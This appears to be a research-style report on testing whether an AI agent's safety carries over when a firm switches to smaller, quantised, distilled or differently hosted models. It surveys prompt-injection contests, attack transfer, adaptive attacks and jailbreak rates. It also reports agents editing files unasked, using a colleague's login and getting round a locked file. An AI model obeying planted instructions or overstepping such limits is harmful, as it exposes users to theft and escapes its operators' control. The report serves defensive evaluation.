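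In about half the cases, the agent could do what the user asked without causing harm. In the rest, it had to refuse, ask the user or suggest something else. The ranges below run from the safest to the least safe model in each group.

| Unsafe actions | Leading models | Other general open-weight models |
|---|---:|---:|
| All cases | 16.9–23.6% | 36.5–52.0% |
| A safe way to do the task existed | 5.4–7.4% | 12.0–21.5% |
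| No safe way existed | 26.8–40.0% | 57.9–82.6% |

When there was no safe way to carry out a request, the leading models most often proposed an alternative, while the open-weight models more often carried it out. Two of the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3 32B, rarely refused anything. Even when Llama's written reasoning described the harm that would follow, about half of its actions were unsafe. Open models tuned for safety did somewhat better overall, at 24.5–47.5%, but they also refused unnecessarily more often.

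These results suggest that a firm moving to a small open model should expect worse judgement in risky cases. They don't isolate the effect of size, because the groups also differ in developer and training, and one of the leading models, GLM-5.1, also has open weights. The rates are also far higher than a firm would see in normal use, because every run in the set was chosen for its risk.

In 45 of 86 cases where a model had acted safely, it acted unsafely after an edit removed the chance for someone to stop the action before it took effect. If the wholesaler plans to drop its human approval step when it changes models, it should also replay the log without that step.

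Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 SWE-chat sessions at a natural point and had Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro continue them. A smaller DeepSeek model simulated the user and the tools for up to three exchanges, and steered each session towards one of three temptations. Starting from real sessions improved realism. A grader asked to pick the more realistic of two transcripts chose the continuation over a real session 42% of the time, compared with 29% for scenarios that Petri had built from scratch.

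One scenario tested whether the agent would change files when the user only asked questions. Kimi changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek in 15 and Terra in 6. Some of these edits touched only comments or notes, and a person who checked a sample didn't count those as violations. In another scenario, the agent's own login failed and it had access to a colleague's. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions, too few to rank the models.

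The third scenario is the most useful for anyone planning a replay. The agent needed to edit a locked file, and each of the three models got round the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against changing locked files, Terra and DeepSeek stopped completely, but Kimi still broke the rule in 13 sessions. A ranking of models based on public logs may therefore change once a firm's own instructions are in the prompt.

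This comparison has some weaknesses. The grader and the simulated user came from DeepSeek, which also made one of the models under test. All the prefixes came from Claude Code, so each model had to continue another model's work. In some runs the simulated user never created the temptation, so the agent looked safe without being tested.

Users in coding sessions also react to the agent, and their recorded reactions stop making sense once a new model does something different. For example, a developer's complaint about a premature change doesn't apply if the new model hasn't made one. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) infers from the recording what the user wanted and what prompted each message, then has a simulated user respond on that basis. It replayed 58 sessions through five models from three companies and scored how much of the work each model completed and how many messages it needed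 from the user.

The models' ranking depended on how people worked. GPT-6 Sol came first when none of the user's requests depended on something that came up during the work, and fourth when some did. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna was fourth overall, but second when the opening request was detailed. The ranking measured usefulness, not safety, but there is no obvious reason for safety rankings to be less sensitive to the mix of users.

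Sheahan and Carroll compared their chat results with failure rates in live use, but none of these three studies did so, and none used an office agent like the wholesaler's. Public logs are a reasonable way to drop weak candidates before paying for a larger test, but a firm's own log is likely to be more informative for the final choice. When Kim and colleagues had 16 people compare replays of their own coding sessions, 14 changed their ranking of the agents, and 12 concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for that session. They saw at most three turns from each agent, which is enough to judge the quality of some code but unlikely to include a rare and expensive mistake.

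## Replaying prompt-injection attacks on smaller and other models

Logged attacks are a better test of whether safety carries over to another model than ordinary mail or the public coding logs. Ordinary mail rarely tests an agent hard, and hardly anybody in the coding logs was trying to trick one. Somebody wrote each attack to make an agent misbehave, and grading is usually easy because the agent either makes the tool call the attacker wanted or doesn't. A tester also needs fewer attacks than ordinary emails. In the earlier example, the wholesaler's two models differed only on the risky 2% of prefixes, so most of a 2,000-prefix replay was mail that both models handled safely. However, attackers write for the model they are targeting, so their emails may be a poor test of a different one.

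### Emails written to attack two small models

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that produced the public dataset closest to the wholesaler's problem. A simulated user asked an email assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. One of the messages came from a contestant playing the attacker, who won if the assistant used its email tool to send a particular text to the attacker's address and no defence caught the attack. The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, a small open model from Microsoft, or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 distinct emails.

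After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on four models that no contestant had targeted:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 22.8% |

GPT-4o is larger than GPT-4o-mini but still obeyed more than half of the attacks. Meta trained SecAlign specifically to resist prompt injection, and attacks on it succeeded less than 5% of the time on older benchmarks. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on agent benchmarks.

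GPT-4o obeyed 58% of a subset of the 208,095 emails, probably attacks that had already worked. Abdelnabi and colleagues don't specify the subset when they describe the model replay. In the contest's first phase, only about 11% of submissions got the assistant to call the email tool, and fewer than 1% met every condition. The researchers tested their attack detectors on the roughly 29,000 emails that had triggered the tool, and they may have used the same set for the models. If so, the table shows how often an attack that worked on a small model also works on another one.

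GPT-5 mini obeyed about twice as many attacks as GPT-5, which is some evidence that the smaller model is weaker at resisting them. But the results don't include a reasoning setting for GPT-5 mini, so the difference may partly reflect how long GPT-5 reasoned. Both models were protected by receiving the emails as tool results.

The text around an attack also affects whether it succeeds. Fewer teams beat GPT-4o-mini when the assistant read two emails than when it read ten. Moving the attacks from the email assistant to a simple coding agent cut GPT-4o's rate from 58% to 37%. Replaying attack emails one at a time, outside the mailbox, may therefore measure a different risk from the one the firm faces.

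### A competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a larger competition that included stronger models. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a graphical interface.

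Each scenario fixed the conversation up to the point where outside text arrived, and the contestant wrote part of that text. The model then took one turn, which could include several tool calls. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. Contestants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked for the providers' extra filters to be off. Real attackers would usually know less and face more obstacles.

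Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other models in between. They succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace for every model, so even against Opus, attackers kept succeeding about once every 200 attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues then chose 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each pair of model and scenario, and ran each one once on all 13 models and two others. (Models that couldn't process images got 2,449.) Opus 4.5 obeyed 2.5% of them and Qwen3 VL 235B obeyed 53%. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first beaten:

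- The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model.
- Attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 12–69% of the time on other models.
- None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and 1% worked on Sonnet, although 25–64% worked on the more vulnerable models.

This suggests that any attack that has succeeded against a firm's agent on a strong model is likely to succeed against many of the cheaper models the firm could switch to.

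The replay results depend partly on how the attacks were chosen. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, obeyed 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may well be safer, but it also had an advantage because some attacks were chosen for having succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none for having succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks also often failed when repeated on the model they had originally succeeded against, although Claude and GPT models obeyed at least half of theirs again. A single run is therefore an unreliable guide to any one attack.

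### The same 630 attacks on six models

Selection is less of a problem if every model gets the same attacks from the start. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 everyday tasks with 35 attack templates to make 630 tests on copies of six popular websites. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a button or link that took it to the attacker's site.

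Attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 also succeeded against the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

Much of that asymmetry arises because far more attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 (273) than against GPT-5 (80). The published rates imply that 71 attacks succeeded against both, which is 89% of GPT-5's total but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. Even if every attack that succeeded against GPT-5 had also succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, the 26% would have risen only to 29% (80/273). The 82.5% is better evidence of a shared weakness, because it is about three times the other five models' average success rate over all 630 attacks, which was 28%.

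A firm with a strong model usually has a different kind of log, made up mainly of attacks that failed. The same rates show what would happen if it replayed only the 550 attacks that GPT-5 resisted:

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Obeyed, of all 630 attacks | Obeyed, of the 550 that GPT-5 resisted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 80 (13%) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 128 (20%) | 56 (10%) |
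| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 192 (30%) | 129 (23%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 171 (27%) | 106 (19%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 273 (43%) | 202 (37%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 104 (17%) | 45 (8%) |

GPT-5 resisted all 550 attacks, but DeepSeek-R1 followed the injected instructions in 202 of them, which a firm could not have predicted from GPT-5's results alone. However, GPT-5 had no failures because of how the cases were selected, and replaying them on GPT-5 as a control might produce a few.

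Llama 4 Maverick seems almost as safe as GPT-5 across all 630 attacks, but it completed only 22% of the tasks when it was not under attack. Scoring safety and task success together is meant to expose this problem.

### Whether smaller models are weaker

Comparing larger and smaller models from the same family gives mixed results. The table adds two tests to the contests described above. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) ran the same 1,068 attacks on each of 28 models, using a web page with hidden instructions to leak a company secret. *INFUSE* (Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) tested command-line agents on malicious instructions in files and program output.

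| Test | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 1.3% |
| Replayed contest emails | GPT-5: 22.8% | GPT-5 mini: 47.0% |
| Command-line agents | GPT-5: 26.3% | GPT-5 Nano: 8.4% |
| Command-line agents | Gemma 3 27B: 13.8% | Gemma 3 12B: 18.7% |
| Command-line agents | Qwen2.5 32B: 25.7% | Qwen2.5 14B: 20.9% |
| Web page | Qwen3 235B: 28.3% | Qwen3 32B: 8.2% |
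| Web page | Hermes 4 405B: 0.1% | Hermes 4 70B: 6.0% |

Rall and colleagues found no clear relationship between parameter count and attack success, but models from the same provider tended to have similar rates. Dziemian and colleagues also concluded that model family and training matter more than general capability. In Dziemian's competition, attacks succeeded more often against the smaller Claude models, with Sonnet 4.5 in the middle at 1.0%. Haiku could reason before answering and the other two couldn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

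GPT-5 Nano is the most striking exception to the idea that smaller models are more vulnerable to attack. It may not have been capable enough to do what the attacker wanted. Under attack, it completed 63.3% of its tasks, according to the language-model grader, while GPT-5 completed 94.3%. If every successful attack occurred in a run where the model also finished its task, the attack success rate among completed runs would be 13% for Nano and 28% for GPT-5. Using only the results that code could check, the rates would be 19% and 42%. On either measure, the gap narrows, but GPT-5's rate is still about twice Nano's.

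This adjustment is rough, since Nano may have failed to carry out some malicious instructions even in runs where it finished the user's task. But the language-model grader also counted partial attempts, so an agent that tried to obey and failed could still count as compromised. Being less capable doesn't reliably protect other small models either. Llama-3.2-3B completed only 13.8% of its tasks under attack but was compromised in 29.9% of runs.

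Nguyen and colleagues suggest a different explanation for GPT-5's high rate. It often treated the attacker's instructions as necessary steps in the task and carried them out along with the user's work. Following every instruction in a project file is useful, but it also means following any that an attacker adds. That could help explain why a less thorough model did better here, though the study didn't test this directly.

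GPT-5 Nano also obeyed none of the 1,068 attacks in the web-page test. The attacks were 12 versions of each of 89 templates, so an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate is more reasonable than the 0.3% that the rule of three would give if all the attacks were independent. Rall and colleagues don't report how often each model could complete the steps of the attack when legitimately asked to, so GPT-5 Nano may have been cautious or may have been unable to carry out the attacks.

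More recent attack success rates are lower, but they don't show how much model size matters. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude obey fewer than 1% of attacks transferred from Gray Swan's competition. It gives one figure for the recent Gemini models, without separating large from small. For cheaper models, *AutoPI* (2026) reports that a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded in 4.1% of scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 10.4% on Qwen3.6-35B running locally. It didn't test Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 because its full set of attacks would have cost too much, so it doesn't show how much safety a firm would lose by choosing Haiku.

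Asking the candidate model to identify attacks isn't a good substitute for replaying them. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some models could recognise malicious instructions when asked to look for them but still followed the same instructions while doing a task. Claude Haiku 4.5 also flagged about two thirds of harmless pages, so a high detection rate can mean that a model flags most pages, harmful or not.

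### Why a clean replay is weak evidence

Suppose the wholesaler replays 100 old attack emails through the candidate and it obeys none. The argument against treating this as proof of safety has three premises:

1. Attackers wrote the emails for the original model, often revising them in response to what it did.
2. They will do the same to the candidate once the firm starts using it.
3. Attacks revised for a particular model work on it more often than attacks written for another.

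If all three are true, the replay will underestimate how often attackers can succeed against the candidate.

There is good evidence that people tailor their attacks to the model they are targeting. In LLMail-Inject, contestants learned after each submission which steps had worked. Teams that eventually succeeded averaged 89 submissions before first beating a text classifier and 506 before first beating a language-model judge. Phi-3 was vulnerable to direct instructions, while GPT-4o-mini required attacks that seemed to fit the user's task. The case for tailoring is weaker when attackers get little feedback, as in Irarrázaval's email challenge, where the agent was told not to reply.

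Whether attackers will adapt to the candidate depends on who they are. Somebody sending the same message to thousands of companies probably won't study the wholesaler's agent. A determined attacker might, and switching to an open model would make this easier, because the attacker could download the same weights and practise in private. In LLMail-Inject, people adapted when the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks in the second phase. The original text classifier detected 60% of successful attacks from the first phase but only 43% of those from the second.

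Adapting an attack can greatly increase its success rate. Chen and colleagues collected malicious instructions that a commercial browser agent had encountered on real websites. The instructions succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks when replayed unchanged, depending on the target agent, and on 30.66–95.41% when a program revised each failed attack using the agent's response. Some of the increase comes from having several attempts instead of one, but real attackers can also try more than once.

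Smaller changes can also make attacks succeed more often. In some of their attacks, Korgul and colleagues rewrote at most 20% of the text to refer to the user's task. Across six models, successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 on a food-delivery task. They chose two particularly vulnerable tasks, so the effect may be smaller on others.

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adapting attacks still works on models that resist nearly all the old ones. They disabled the Gemini models' external protections and had AI agents search for attacks that would trigger an unrelated, usually harmless tool call. Using such a call separates a model's resistance to planted instructions from its ability to recognise a dangerous action. The agents found successful attacks even on the most robust models, and more capable attackers were more successful against every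 target. A candidate model that refuses to reveal a password may therefore still follow a planted instruction that looks harmless.

The difference between what a replay measures and what an attacker can achieve can be written simply. Let s(a) be the probability that the candidate obeys attack a, let L be the logged attacks, and let A be all the attacks somebody could write, including those in L. Then

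average s(a) in L ≤ highest s(a) in L ≤ highest s(a) in A.

A replay estimates the average on the left, but a determined attacker looks for the maximum on the right. A logged attack that works gives a lower bound on that maximum, which could still have any value if every logged attack fails.

The browser results illustrate why a small replay with no failures is weak evidence of safety. An agent that obeys 0.49% of unchanged attacks would get through 100 independent ones without a failure about 61% of the time, even though adapted attacks beat every agent in that test on at least 30% of tasks. If the wholesaler thought the candidate was equally likely to be safe or to be like that agent, a replay of 100 attacks with no failures should raise its confidence that the candidate is safe only from 50% to about 62%. Replaying 1,000 attacks would produce at least one failure from that agent 99% of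 the time, but it wouldn't expose an agent that resists every old attack and obeys new ones.

### When a failure is strong evidence

If the candidate obeys one of the 100 emails, the firm has found an attack that an outsider can send again unchanged. Suppose the email works in 30% of 20 repeats. At that rate, ten copies would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, if the agent handles each separately.

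Fixed attacks can expose serious weaknesses even in models that weren't used to develop them. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes a test of 100 attacks generated by a program that had trained against GPT-OSS-20B. With both target models at medium reasoning effort, the attacks succeeded 91% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 75% on the larger GPT-OSS-120B. According to the paper, a low success rate in such a test wouldn't establish that a model is robust to attacks adapted to it.

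Before rejecting the candidate, the tester should check that the failure would also happen in the firm's own system. The cause might instead be the harness, or a translation error that presented the attacker's email as a request from the user. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in a simple command-line harness and replayed them in the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, without changing the model or task. Only 102 of the 456 attacks worked again. Some might also have failed on a second attempt in the original harness, but a drop that large suggests the harness had a substantial effect.

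A failure alone also doesn't show that the candidate is worse than the original. Many of the 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 would succeed against it again, so replaying only those attacks could make a weaker model look no worse than Opus. The control replay is therefore as important for attacks as for ordinary mail.

### Whether fixed attacks allow a fair comparison

One reply to the selection argument is that a firm choosing between two models only needs to know which is safer, and that giving both the same attacks is a fair test. This is partly right, because a fixed set of attacks removes the differences in attackers' skill and effort that affect a model's score in a live competition. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to resist injection, treats resistance to fixed attacks and resistance to adaptive attacks as separate questions and claims to have answered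 only the first.

Resistance to fixed attacks is useful in itself because many real attackers don't tailor their messages. The success rate of unmodified attacks may be a reasonable guide to the wholesaler's risk from mass mailings, provided the logged attacks resemble the ones it will receive.

The comparison is fair only if neither model influenced which attacks are in the set. The 630 website attacks meet this condition reasonably well, but the log of a firm's existing agent doesn't. In an extreme example from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), machine-optimised attacks developed on Qwen3-4B succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on Qwen3-32B and 1.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used only cases where the attack had already worked on Qwen3-4B. The results show that these attacks transfer poorly between families, but not that Gemini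 is 30 times as safe.

The bias can also favour the original model, if the log contains only attacks that it resisted. A control replay removes the part of this advantage due to luck, but not the part due to selecting attacks that the original model consistently resists.

Even with a neutral set, the model that resists fixed attacks better may not do better once attackers adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences on Qwen3-4B. The average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and some defences that had done well against the fixed ones failed up to half the time. The adaptive tests used 40 especially vulnerable cases, compared with 420 for the fixed attacks, so the choice of cases probably explains part of the rise.

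The wholesaler could reduce the bias by adding attacks that nobody developed against either model. It could also have a language model write new attacks based on the general types of attack found in old ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 this way, without revising any that failed. GPT-5.4-mini obeyed 90 of them (18%) and GPT-5.2 obeyed 10 (2%), so the two models still differed on the new attacks.

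A stronger test gives an adaptive attacker the same number of attempts against the original and the candidate in isolated copies of the firm's system. *AutoPI* uses the same attacking model against every target to keep the comparison fair. If the attacker succeeds only against the candidate, that is evidence against switching. If it fails against both, the search may just have been poor. In *RAISED*, an existing adaptive tool had no successes to learn from in most cases, and the paper explicitly does not treat this as evidence of robustness.

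Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text from controlling its actions, rather than relying on the model alone. For the wholesaler, the supplier database could reject any change to bank details that a person hasn't approved. This would block that kind of theft even if an attack that wasn't in the replay succeeded against the new model.

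## The same weights run locally, compressed or by another host

Suppose the wholesaler tests an open model through a commercial host, likes the results, and downloads the model to run on its own machines. The two copies have the same name but may behave differently because they use different compression or server software, or because only the host adds a filter or system prompt.

### Rounding the weights

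Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. A 4-bit copy has only 16 possible values for each weight, so the software splits the weights into small groups and often spaces 16 levels evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group. If a group runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the levels are 0.05 apart, and a weight w becomes

−0.30 + 0.05 × round((w + 0.30) / 0.05).

Rounding changes weights of 0.12, −0.07 and 0.33 to 0.10, −0.05 and 0.35. Each error is only 0.02, but that can reverse a close decision. Suppose the model passes a bank request to a person when the weighted sum of the inputs 2, 1 and −0.5 is above zero. The sum is 0.005 before rounding and −0.025 afterwards. With 8 bits there are 256 levels about 0.003 apart, and the sum stays positive.

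The rounding methods AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose rounded values that change the model's output as little as possible. Q4_K_M is a popular format for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers.

Some models have no 16-bit original to compare with. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 with 4-bit weights, according to its model card, and trained Kimi K3 for 4-bit weights too, according to SemiAnalysis. For these models, the official release is the reference.

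### Refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantised copies of six small models with the most precise available copy of each model. In ten of the quantised copies, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points even though text quality improved or barely fell.

| Format | Copies tested | Refusals fell, quality didn't | Largest change in refusals, by a language-model grader (points) |
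|---|---:|---:|---:|
| llama.cpp, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.7 |
| llama.cpp, 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| llama.cpp, 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| llama.cpp, 2 bits | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The changes were smaller when scored by the grader than by the measure Kadadekar used for the counts, so the 3-bit case is borderline. The largest AWQ and GPTQ drops are too big for the choice of measure to explain. For the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.

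The name of a compression method, such as AWQ, GPTQ or Q4_K_M, isn't enough to predict how safely a particular download will behave. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 points less often than the original. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports different results for Kaya's own copies of the same model, made with the same two methods. The AWQ copy showed no clear change on jailbreak prompts (requests written to get round a model's refusals), and the GPTQ copy complied with 5 points fewer of them. The two studies also used different prompts. Kaya had to discard a GPTQ copy of another model because the conversion had ruined it.

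In Kaya's main experiment, compressing models to a standard 4-bit format changed their safety behaviour in both directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. According to the automatic grader, Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies that the tester had started for it 18.0% of the time at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. A third model showed no significant change.

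Kaya tested whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect by shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise. The resulting changes averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors also reversed the estimated effect on each model. The direction of the effect therefore depended on the particular rounding errors. With errors half the real size, Llama's rate of complying with jailbreaks already fell by 5.8 points, but its score on a standard check of how well it predicts text hardly changed, so a firm can't use such a check in place of a safety test.

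None of Kaya's 8-bit copies had a significantly different rate of harmful replies from the original model after correction for multiple tests. But in the test with a forced start, the grader labelled the 8-bit copy's reply differently from the original's on 3–10% of prompts, with changes in both directions. An 8-bit copy is a useful control for a 4-bit one because it shows how many labels change without a significant change in the overall rate.

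### Prompt injection and tool use

There is much less evidence about prompt injection. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on Qwen-2.5-7B and 42.5% on Qwen-2.5-14B. The models differed in size and only the larger one had 4-bit weights, so the comparison can't show how compression affected the results. The wholesaler could test this for its own model by replaying the same attacks at both precisions.

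*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested tool-using agents on simulated customer-service tasks at 16, 8 and 4 bits. On telecom tasks, the share of Gemma-4-31B's calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits. Its success rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per run and the agent usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues counted only runs with at most two failed calls as successes, the gap in success rate between 16 and 4 bits grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

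The 4-bit model almost always named the same wrong tools as the 16-bit one, but more often. Models that rarely made this mistake at 16 bits mostly still rarely made it at 4 bits, and only two of the ten combinations of model and task type got significantly worse. At 8 bits, no model's rate of wrong tool names on the telecom tasks changed significantly. If unsafe calls follow the same pattern, which the study didn't test, compression would be riskiest for a model that already makes unsafe calls at full precision.

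Running a model at more bits doesn't always help an agent recover from errors. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) reports that one Qwen model's rate of recovery from tool failures was 35 points higher at 8 bits than at 4 with one prompt, but 50 points lower with another. A replay should therefore use the firm's own prompt.

### Distilled models

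A distilled model has different weights from the model it imitates, although its name may suggest otherwise. A developer makes one by training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, is a small Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1.

Training a model on a teacher model's safe answers can make it easier to jailbreak, as happened to three models in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). When the same models were trained on simple refusals instead, jailbreak success fell by 6.7 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.7 for Qwen3-8B, but still rose by 7.0 for Gemma-2-2B. The choice of training answers therefore seems to cause much of the damage. Training on harmless tasks can also weaken refusals, and *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge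 Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the prompt templates used in training made this worse.

The effects also differ by type of behaviour. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled reasoning models agreed with stereotypes in 10.5% of ordinary cases, compared with 4.9% for standard instruction-tuned models. But in one attack test, they leaked private information in 49.7% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the standard models. The wholesaler would have to replay its mail through the student model, because neither the teacher's record nor a general safety score would show which behaviours had carried over.

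A distilled model's refusals may also be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused depended heavily on the opening sentence of its reasoning, whereas GPT-OSS-20B reached its decision more gradually. This is possibly because the distilled model learned to imitate the form of its teacher's reasoning without its full function.

### Server software

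Even uncompressed weights can behave differently in different programs. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran identical 16-bit weights in several programs at temperature zero. The share of jailbreaks that worked on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. The model scored 78.5% on a maths test in the reference software and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally.

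Much of that maths gap came from two hidden defaults. Ollama applied a repetition penalty, which discourages a model from reusing words, and added an extra token at the start of the prompt. Correcting the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and correcting the extra token raised it by 7.4. A repetition penalty could plausibly also make an email agent miscopy an account number.

Tool calls depend on the server even more. It has to insert the tool descriptions into the prompt using the model's chat template, then parse the model's text back into a structured call. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, found that Ollama rejected every request with tools for Phi-3 and Gemma-3, although the same weights answered in llama.cpp. Their harness saved each rejection as an ordinary reply from the model, so a simple analysis would have scored both models at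 0% for tool calls. In a safety replay, the same mistake would give both models perfect scores, because a rejected request produces no unsafe tool calls.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer using vLLM, another widely used server, to run Kimi K2 on 4,000 requests that had produced about 1,290 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service. At first, vLLM produced only 218. It had left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, turned empty messages into stray text, and couldn't read some of the model's call identifiers. After Moonshot corrected the model's chat template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007.

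Most of the remaining errors occurred when Kimi called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but weren't available for the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the tokens the model can produce, but vLLM had no equivalent. If the wholesaler withdrew its payment tool halfway through a run, a local copy might still call it, so the harness should reject any call to a tool that isn't on the current list.

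A downloaded model usually lacks the host's content filters too. The earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.8 show how much a provider's safeguards can matter, so testing a model through a filtered service is poor evidence of how it behaves when run locally without a filter.

### Differences between hosts

Moving to a commercial host avoids the local setup but hides most of these choices. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that hosts of the same open models differed in context length and error handling. A shorter context could cut off the rule that only a person may change payment details. When a request failed, some hosts reported success and returned an empty reply, which a careless grader would mark safe.

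Moonshot built a replay test because customers reported that Kimi worked better on some hosts than others. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and checks two things. The first is whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service, using the F1 score

F1 = 2B / (H + M),

where B is the number of requests on which both make a call, and H and M are the numbers on which the host and Moonshot do. The second is whether the calls have a valid format. These are some of the results from November 2025:

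| Model and host | Requests with a tool call | F1 | Valid format |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2 0905, Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 84% | 100% |
| Kimi K2 0905, Together | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72% |
| Kimi K2 0905, Groq | 1,042 | 70% | 100% |
| Kimi K2 0905, Nebius | 644 | 51% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 76% | 100% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Chutes | 3,657 | 68% | 83% |

Moonshot's F1 scores come from running its own service repeatedly, so they serve as a control replay. Even these runs of the official service score only 76–84% against each other, so a host that scores 80% may be fine. On these figures, Nebius's copy clearly wasn't fine, because it made a call on only about 38% of the requests where Moonshot's did. A replay that counted only unsafe calls could have made it look cautious. Chutes had the opposite problem, making calls on 91% of all requests.

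Four hosts of K2 0905 had valid formats for 72–73% of their calls, close to the 73–76% that Moonshot measured for the open-source servers SGLang and vLLM. That suggests a shared software problem rather than hosts secretly using worse weights. Moonshot itself sells access to Kimi, so it has an interest in these comparisons, but it published the code and half of the test requests. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a broader set of checks and traces many odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. None of the new checks tests refusals or prompt injection.

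Services that route each request to one of several hosts add further variation. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight models classify each of a set of political sentences 100 times through OpenRouter at temperature zero. Depending on the model, 26–92% of the sentences got the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware, the labels never changed. For five of the models, most of the variation arose within single hosts, so choosing one host reduces the variation but doesn't remove it.

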